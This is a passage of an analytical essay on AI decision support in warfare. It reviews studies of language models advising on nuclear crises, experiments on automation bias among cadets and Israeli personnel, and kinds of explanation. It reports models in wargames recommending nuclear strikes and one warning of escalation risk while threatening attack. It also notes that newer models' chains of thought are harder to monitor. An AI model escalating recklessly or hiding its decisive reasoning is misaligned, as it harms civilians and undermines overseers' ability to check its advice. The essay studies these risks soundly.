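All five models exceeded that level when given the same prompt 20 times. Two answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, are an example. One proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. The other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences for the task force and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against the militia boats.

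Part of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. To test the effect of wording alone, the researchers set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still varied about as much as answers to an unchanged prompt at a low temperature of 0.2. This effect is smaller than the study's abstract suggests. Changing the crisis, the country or the model's role had a larger effect, but different advice might be appropriate in those cases.

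Even a mild effect of wording matters in a headquarters, because two officers will rarely phrase a question identically. An officer who wants to attack can keep rephrasing the question, perhaps without realising it, until the software recommends attacking. Inconsistency also limits accuracy on a question with one right answer, since a model that splits its answers three to two can be right at most 60% of the time. In a crisis, though, two sensible advisers might disagree. Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure how much human experts differ from one another, so their scores can't show that the models were less consistent than people.

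A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), followed in August 2026. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that develops military AI. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country receiving the advice, which produced 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The models responded to these by choosing between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

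All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, but even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would produce five matching answers on only about 44% of prompts. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42%. A user who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be so different.

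Asking a model the same question several times is therefore an easy precaution that gives a useful warning when the answers disagree, though agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, but Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, wanted to see how models behave when a crisis lasts many turns and each side can build a reputation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games in all.

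In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, which only the side that had the accident knew about.

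In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes rather than an all-out attack. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, which understates the result. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

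GPT-5.2 played very differently when the game had a deadline, which is the most important result for anyone testing an adviser. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, rarely going beyond nuclear posturing. In games with a fixed last turn, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. With 21 games, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

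### How much of the result comes from the game

Payne's rules gave the models a reason to escalate. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation also reduced both sides' forces, but a model that made concessions while its opponent did not would lose territory. The lack of concessions may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

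Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object more broadly that wargames exist to study how people make decisions, and a game between language models produces data only about language models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach a model's training data.

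This is a strong argument against using the games to predict what a president would do, but a much weaker one against using them to test software, since anyone choosing software for advice wants data about that software. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can teach us about models. The remaining question is whether a result would hold with a different prompt.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows that changing a prompt's language or adding one instruction can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in a conflict with one that had no nuclear weapons, in what the prompt described as an academic game. Launching guaranteed victory, and nobody could retaliate. In one version, the country was already winning easily and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching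 in 40% of the runs in English and in none of the runs in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

| Study | Set-up | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Launching wins at once, with no retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
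| Payne | Escalation gains territory, but the enemy can strike back | Used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of games; never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

A headline about how often "AI" chooses nuclear war could use any of these numbers. None of them is a property of GPT-5.2 alone.

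But the models also behaved differently under identical rules. GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's games for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude Sonnet 4 against itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. In Touchent's English runs where the country was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. A fixed game can therefore reveal differences between models, even if it can't show how they would behave in a real headquarters.

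Jensen and colleagues conclude that buyers should test the whole system they intend to use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, and vary the country it advises. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but a buyer should know about it.

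Limiting models to a fixed list of options can also distort results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine two options or attach a condition. In most of these cases, at least one of two reviewers thought the proposal was closest to the option the model had usually picked from the original list, so the list had simplified the advice more than changed it.

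The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are out of date. How the results varied with deadlines, languages and scoring is a better guide to what testers should check in newer models.

### Whether the models lack common sense

With the 2024 models, a simulated pacifist behaved like a simulated sociopath, which gave critics good grounds for saying that language models have no common sense. That complaint fits the 2026 models less well. In Payne's games, these models worked out from past behaviour which opponents were bluffing and considered how an accident would look to the other side. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear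 use, so the prompt called the exercise a game. Launching nuclear weapons to win a board game isn't obviously foolish, and many people would do it.

The models do not consistently apply what they know. Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians or morality. In the English runs where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the same facts each time but raised such concerns in only 13 of 30 answers. It launched in one of those 13 and in 11 of the other 17.

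A model may warn about a risk without changing its recommendation, so a commander who read only the warning could expect different advice. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn.

Users who often see a language model raise sensible objections may also be reassured when it raises none. Similarly, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike.

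## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

Real operations rarely show how much software changed someone's mind, because nobody records what the person would have decided without it. Researchers can measure this in experiments by asking people for their own judgement on questions with known answers, then giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how many change their answers.

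### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then did ten harder trials, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

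After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. They read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random, so even the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about half the time.

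Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. About half of all recommendations would have contradicted the first answer, so if people changed only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. The description of the adviser had a small effect. People changed their answers 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as well tested than when it was described as still in testing. A human analyst persuaded people more often than an AI did when the adviser was described as well tested, but less often when it was described as still in testing.

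These figures alone do not show automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy by following an adviser that is right half the time, and gains accuracy if the adviser is right more often.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They scored each participant's background from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, exposure to AI, and experience with programming and AI products. They expected people with no background to be wary, people with a little to be overconfident, and people with a lot to be more balanced. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

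The results roughly fit. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest background score, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. But the drop at the top is less certain than it looks. The predictions come from an equation for the log-odds of changing an answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing. If $b$ is the background score and other factors are held constant, then

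$$\text{log-odds} = \text{constant} + 1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2$$

This equation gives 16% only when $b$ is 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where it gives about 19%. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. So it is safer to say that reliance rises with a little knowledge and then falls back to roughly where it began.

Half the advice was right, so changing answers less often is not necessarily an improvement. A better measure is the share of changes that corrected an error instead of creating one. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This is their best evidence that knowledge helps people judge advice, although people who know more about AI may also have been paying more attention.

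### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 participants from the earlier 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison covers only AI advice on the easier pictures, where a careful viewer could still check the advice by looking at the aircraft.

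| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to match wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all these trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make a commission error. The predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% exclude those trials and are more informative, but they still include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were as accurate as answers in practice, cadets who were right at first followed wrong advice about 11% of the time, and members of the public about 35% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with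 AI help, used this stricter measure and found that AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they have the same denominator.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary table, so the ratio between them is more reliable than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group.

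*What is Human in Judgment?* interprets this as well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help the cadets, because the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one. They were responding to a claim about testing, which in a real headquarters would be useful only if it was true and the tests resembled current conditions. An analyst could have learned little from extensive testing in Afghanistan about how Maven's detectors would perform in the Philippines.

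### People who already agreed

The two groups' rates of algorithm aversion are almost identical, and far higher than their rates of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* draws two conclusions that the trial counts do not support. The first is that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The second is that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to follow good advice.

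The study counted a trial as aversion if the participant did not follow correct advice, and it defined following as changing an answer to match the advice. Under this definition, a participant whose first answer already matched the correct advice would count as averse to it, because they had nothing to change.

The reported cases of aversion appear to include people who agreed with the adviser. About half of the trials should have had correct advice, which is 258 for the cadets and 796 for the public. The reported cases amount to 89% and 90% of those trials. But people can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, they were wrong in about 59 of the cadets' trials and 382 of the public's. At least 170 of the cadets' 229 reported cases, and 336 of the public's 718, would then be people who agreed with the adviser.

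The two rates are therefore close mainly because both groups received correct advice about half the time by chance. Each rate is roughly 50% minus the small share of trials in which someone adopted the correct advice. The paper warns that its measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, but the measure also counts agreement as aversion, which is a more serious problem.

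*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring it in this experiment would require knowing how often participants who were wrong at first kept their answer after receiving correct advice. The published totals are not precise enough for this. Subtracting 229 from 258 leaves about 29 trials in which a cadet adopted correct advice, but chance could easily have moved the 258 by 20 in either direction, which would put the result anywhere from about 9 to 49. The records of individual trials would show the actual rate. Until somebody publishes that analysis, the experiment provides evidence about commission errors but almost none about aversion.

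### Other explanations for the cadets' results

Cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, not because they understood AI better. After adjustment for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower. But the practice scores come from only five two-choice questions, so they are a poor measure of skill. In the public sample, guessing alone would produce about four-fifths of the variation in these scores, so adjusting for them removes only part of the difference in skill.

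A practice score of 52% could also mean that many members of the public were not trying. People who click at random will sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, and the study would count some of those changes as automation bias. Researchers could check for this by counting how often people changed an answer after the adviser had agreed with it.

The three-year gap between the surveys also adds uncertainty, because hardly anyone had used a modern chatbot in 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that the gap matters little because the task had not changed and most people still know little about AI. The pictures were the same, but people's reactions to AI advice may have changed. A little more knowledge could have made the public more reliant on AI by 2025, based on Horowitz and Kahn's own curve, while bad experiences with chatbots could have made them less reliant. The groups also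 differed in nationality, since the public sample came from nine countries, and the analysis does not adjust for this.

The study also can't show that training caused the difference, because it didn't randomly assign cadets to receive training. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of a class volunteered to answer the survey. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the result. Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A fairer test would train a random half of a class and then give everyone the task.

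The cadets had little at stake, since they received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for finishing the survey, however well they did. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were rewarded for accuracy asked for AI advice less and overrode it more. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) similarly found that people in a driving simulator monitored the automation more and took over more often when the simulated risk was higher. Higher stakes might therefore reduce blind reliance. But military work also brings fatigue and multitasking, which *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* identifies as conditions in which people are less likely to catch a system's errors, so the net effect in combat is unknown.

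Finally, the aircraft task could not produce omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. Staff may have made this kind of error before the Minab strike. Other experiments have measured both omission errors and errors from following wrong advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert, and also acted on wrong alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so the software was still useful.

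### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no sign that trainee officers followed advice, whether it was wrong or right. In the experiment, 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

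Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The trainees could also watch the stranger for several seconds, whereas participants in the aircraft task saw a partly hidden object only briefly.

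Ignoring the software was not necessarily good judgement. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published results come from a standard logistic model, they imply that trainees viewing the higher-resolution clips decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, so they would have shot most of the people holding cameras. A tool that correctly identified the camera could have prevented some of those mistakes if the trainees had considered its advice.

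The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the other, higher-resolution set of clips, the coefficient for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with anything from slight harm to a substantial benefit. The result is best read as a failure to detect an effect in simple scenes, not as proof that soldiers ignore such tools.

*What is Human in Judgment?* describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the experiment that showed Australian trainees wrong labels took place about eight months before the cadets did the aircraft task. Both groups were still in training. The Israeli personnel in another experiment were more like the people who use targeting software.

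### What officers say they trust

Surveys of more senior officers measure attitudes rather than decisions. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI technologies in a large war and rated each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). A program varied the technologies' features at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

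Average trust was about 3.8 for the most precise technologies and 3.4 for the least precise. It was about 3.7 when humans and machines shared control and 3.4 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust, while use of the same technology by China or Russia made no clear difference. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust averaging about 2.9 for the technologies that caused the most deaths.

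That last result suggests that the ratings measured more than trust, which Lushenko defines as a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A weapon could perform exactly as expected and still kill many civilians, so officers who rated it lower because of those deaths were probably expressing disapproval as well as doubt about its reliability.

The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes the same survey and reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could easily reach. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. Precision and accuracy are different measures, and the example detector at the start scored about 95% on accuracy but only 15% on precision. An officer who asked for 95% precision and received 95% accuracy could end up trusting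 a very dangerous system.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 university students training as officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets seem more cautious, so youth and familiarity with technology do not lead to a single attitude. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while comparable members of the public agreed.

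People's attitudes to AI may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Among the cadets and members of the public who received wrong advice about aircraft, those who viewed AI more favourably were not measurably more likely to follow the advice.

### Why people check accurate systems less

The adviser in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and no military would knowingly field such a system. But experiments suggest that people can rely too much on better systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

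The likely reason is that checking takes time and attention, and an accurate system rarely rewards the effort. Let $e$ be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the cost of acting on it and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

$$e\,d\,L > c$$

As the system improves, $e$ falls and fewer checks are worthwhile. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that some theorists therefore consider it sensible to check a historically reliable system less. Checking less becomes automation bias when people cut back further than the risk justifies. That can easily happen in targeting, because an operator immediately notices the time and effort each check takes but may never hear about a wrongful strike.

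A more accurate system can even lead people to act on more errors in total. These invented figures are for 1,000 recommendations.

| System's accuracy | Errors | Share of errors the user catches | Errors the user acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

Moving from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the system's errors but doubles the number that get through, because the user has mostly stopped checking. At 99%, fewer errors get through than at 90%, even if the user checks as little as at 95%. An army that buys a better system therefore needs to know both how much more accurate it is and how much less operators will check it.

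Gegoff and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy directly by having 193 participants choose between two uninhabited vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from software that was 65% or 90% reliable. Participants who saw a detailed display of how the software had reached its recommendation rejected 76% of the bad recommendations from the less reliable software and 65% of those from the more reliable software. Those with a less detailed display rejected about as many from either, and the difference over the whole experiment was not statistically significant. People also decided faster and correctly accepted more recommendations with the more reliable software, so this is only modest evidence of complacency.

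Wrong advice had a much larger effect in a medical experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

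Experience helped, but even experts gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, not between systems with and without a good record, so it does not show how many of these errors were due to the ten correct suggestions at the start. Still, it shows that the cadets' low error rate might not last if they used a system they had come to trust.

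### Learning that the adviser is wrong

Participants received no feedback during the ten main aircraft trials, so they had no direct way to discover that the advice was worthless. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. People answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how persuasive people found the model after that experience.

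When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that had always been right did no better (38%) than the one that had always been wrong (48%). Participants did not discover from long conversations alone that a model was unreliable. Jones and colleagues also found that trust tended to start high and fall after evidence of mistakes, instead of building gradually.

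Intelligence officers who rarely learn whether a target was correctly identified could therefore be no better calibrated after years of use than beginners. Training can supply some of the missing feedback. Earlier studies cited in *Check the box!* found that people who encountered a system's errors during training later checked it more and showed less automation bias.

Telling users what kind of errors to expect also helps. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines with an automated recognition system. Those who did not know its false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when it raised many false alarms, although mines were no more common. People who knew the rate hardly changed their behaviour.

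Units could continue this training during normal work by occasionally adding cases with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. They would need to keep these cases away from any real strike. The cases would also need to include both targets the software misses and objects it wrongly flags. Otherwise operators would get better at catching commission errors without learning to look when the system raises no alert.

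## An Israeli targeting experiment: what explanations do to trust

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, cadets or members of the public, and none of them had to decide on an air strike. *Black Box Warfare*, which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to real targeting. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

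### Strikes proposed by software and by officers

Participants read intelligence about a target and decided whether to approve a strike. The intelligence came from the software for some participants and from human intelligence officers for others. In some scenarios the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The University of Haifa's plan for the study, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open which source people would prefer. They might defer to AI because it seemed objective, or distrust it because nobody would be accountable for its mistakes.

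Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers rather than software, especially when collateral damage was high, and that more detailed information eliminated the gap. In the more cautious wording of the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced the aversion to software. A reader who cites the paper's figures in a comment on Schneier's post adds that the explanation consisted of three pieces of source data and appeared in the second experiment.

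If only the second experiment included the source data, the estimated effect of explanation comes from comparing two experiments, and participants weren't randomly assigned to see the data. The two groups might have differed in other ways, such as how recently they had served.

Shereshevsky gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and "eliminated" can cover a range of sizes. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources, and about half of them approved the strike. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of six percentage points in either direction. So even if the measured gap were zero, the real preference for officers could be several points.

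It also matters how the gap closed. Suppose that without source data, participants approved 60% of the officers' strikes and 50% of the software's. With the data, approval of the software's strikes might rise to 60%, or approval of the officers' strikes might fall to 50% because participants could now see how thin the evidence was. Either change would remove the preference for officers, but the first would mean more strikes and the second fewer.

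### Whether lower approval is aversion

Approving fewer strikes when software recommends them than when officers do is algorithm aversion only if the software's recommendations deserve as much trust as the officers'. If participants correctly believed that the software was wrong more often, their caution was sensible.

A simple model shows that this kind of caution would also produce a larger gap when collateral damage is high. Let $p$ be a participant's estimate of the chance that the target is genuine, $B$ the value of hitting a genuine target and $C$ the expected harm to civilians. Someone who weighs these on a single scale, which is a great simplification of the law, approves the strike if

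$$pB > C, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose a participant puts $p$ at 90% for an officer's target and 80% for the software's. If the harm is half as large as the value, both targets exceed the threshold and there is no gap. If the harm is 85% of the value, only the officer's target exceeds it. The participant rates the software the same in both cases, so the larger gap doesn't have to come from a special dislike of letting machines make grave decisions.

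Such a dislike may still exist. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists five sources of reluctance: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, a belief that some human experts know things that algorithms don't, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a tendency to forgive people's errors more easily. Three pieces of source data could reduce the ignorance, but would do little for someone who thinks it wrong for software to choose who dies. If the gap really did close, the participants were probably reluctant more because they lacked information than because they objected on principle. West Point cadets may have treated human and AI advisers much the same because they were only identifying aircraft, which gave them less reason to object morally.

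### Approval and accuracy

Shereshevsky writes that the study found "no evidence of automation bias". This finding is based on comparing strikes proposed by software with strikes proposed by people. Psychologists measure automation bias by comparing people's responses to a system's right and wrong recommendations. The published results cover how often participants approved strikes, but not how often those approvals were correct.

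A person can trust software less than they trust officers and still trust it too much. For example, if participants approved 50% of the strikes the software recommended when only 30% were justified, they would be over-relying on it, no matter how many of the officers' strikes they approved.

The same problem affects the finding about explanations. In the invented example below, a system recommends 100 strikes, 80 of them on genuine targets. Showing source data raises approvals from 70 to 80 in both of the last two rows.

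| | Genuine targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Data makes people more willing to approve | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Data helps people spot errors | 76 | 4 | 95% |

In the second row the explanation leads to two more wrongful strikes, and in the third it prevents ten. A study that counted only approvals would report the same success in both cases. The abstract describes participants' evaluations as "more thoughtful" with explanations. That is encouraging, but someone can think carefully about three pieces of data and still approve the wrong target.

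According to the comment under Schneier's post, participants also approved more strikes if they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or held conservative views. These factors have nothing to do with whether a target is genuine, so approval measured participants' attitudes to force as well as their trust in the source.

To test calibrated reliance, researchers would have to plant errors, for example by giving some participants a file in which the phone belongs to the target's brother. They could then count how often participants rejected the planted errors and how often they rejected sound recommendations, with and without the source data. They would need to test judgments about collateral damage separately, because two officers can agree on who a man is and disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

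### From a survey to a war

The result seems to conflict with reports that officers using Lavender approved some targets in about 20 seconds. But participants in the experiment were free to decide for themselves, whereas Lavender's users reportedly didn't have to review the underlying intelligence and had superiors who demanded more targets. An army whose members are individually sceptical can still approve nearly every target if its procedures don't require them to use their own judgement.

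Decisions in the survey also had no consequences. No militant escaped and no commander complained if participants rejected a strike, and nothing happened if they approved one, so they may have given the answer they thought a responsible soldier should give. This makes the survey a poor guide to how people behave in a busy headquarters, as does the pace of work there. Critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If officers have no time to read the source data, it is of little use to them.

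Soldiers might also take less care to avoid mistakes if they can blame their technology for them, a worry the Australian Army Research Centre describes. A survey about an invented strike can't test this, because respondents can't be blamed for the outcome.

The participants also did not necessarily work in targeting. "Military personnel" is a broad category in a country with conscription, and most soldiers never approve an air strike. The study plan already mentioned reports about AI targeting in Gaza, so participants may have known about the controversy when they answered, unlike officers in October 2023.

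Despite these differences, the study is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. Shereshevsky says legal scholars repeat this assumption without testing it. He describes the work as a single study "with clear limitations" and wants research on when reliance rises or falls.

### Three things called explanation

The explanations in this experiment were source data. "Explanation" can also mean a justification that a model writes or an account of the model's internal computation, and each of the three kinds allows a different check.

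| Explanation | What an operator can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Whether the facts are correct, recent and relevant | Data the software left out, and how much weight it gave the rest |
| Written justification | Whether the argument makes sense and its claims are true | Whether the argument had anything to do with the answer |
| Traced computation | Which features or concepts affected the answer | Whether the data going in were true |

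Input data is the most useful of these to an intelligence officer, who may know that a phone changed hands last week or that a photograph is seven years old. But somebody, or some program, has to choose which data to display. Suppose the screen shows that a man shares a WhatsApp group with a militant, recently changed his phone and recently moved house. If each of these is true of 10% of civilians, and they are independent, all three are true of one civilian in 1,000. Even a combination that sounds this damning would match 2,000 people in a population of two million civilians, and more in wartime. The officer would also need to see the evidence against the conclusion and know how many innocent people match the same description.

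A written justification is easier to read, and its individual claims may be worth looking up. But it is a weak guide to how the model reached its answer, and may be getting weaker for recent models. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An officer who reads such a model's reasoning may miss the step that decided the answer.

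How hard it is to trace a computation depends on the type of software. If a program scores people by adding up weighted characteristics, an engineer can trace any score exactly. The engineer might find that 40 of a man's 85 points came from changing his phone, and conclude that the rule makes no sense in wartime. A large language model is harder to trace because it has billions of internal numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

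Researchers can recover some of that meaning. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers in a middle layer into words. It uses Jacobians, tables of how much each number in a later layer would change if a number in the middle layer changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large amount of text. Some positions produce tables noisy enough to spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the model's activity into clusters, computes a separate table for each, mostly discards the clusters that give poor translations, and filters out spurious words. This version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but an officer shouldn't take a single readout as proof of what the model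 was doing, because the output needs filtering.

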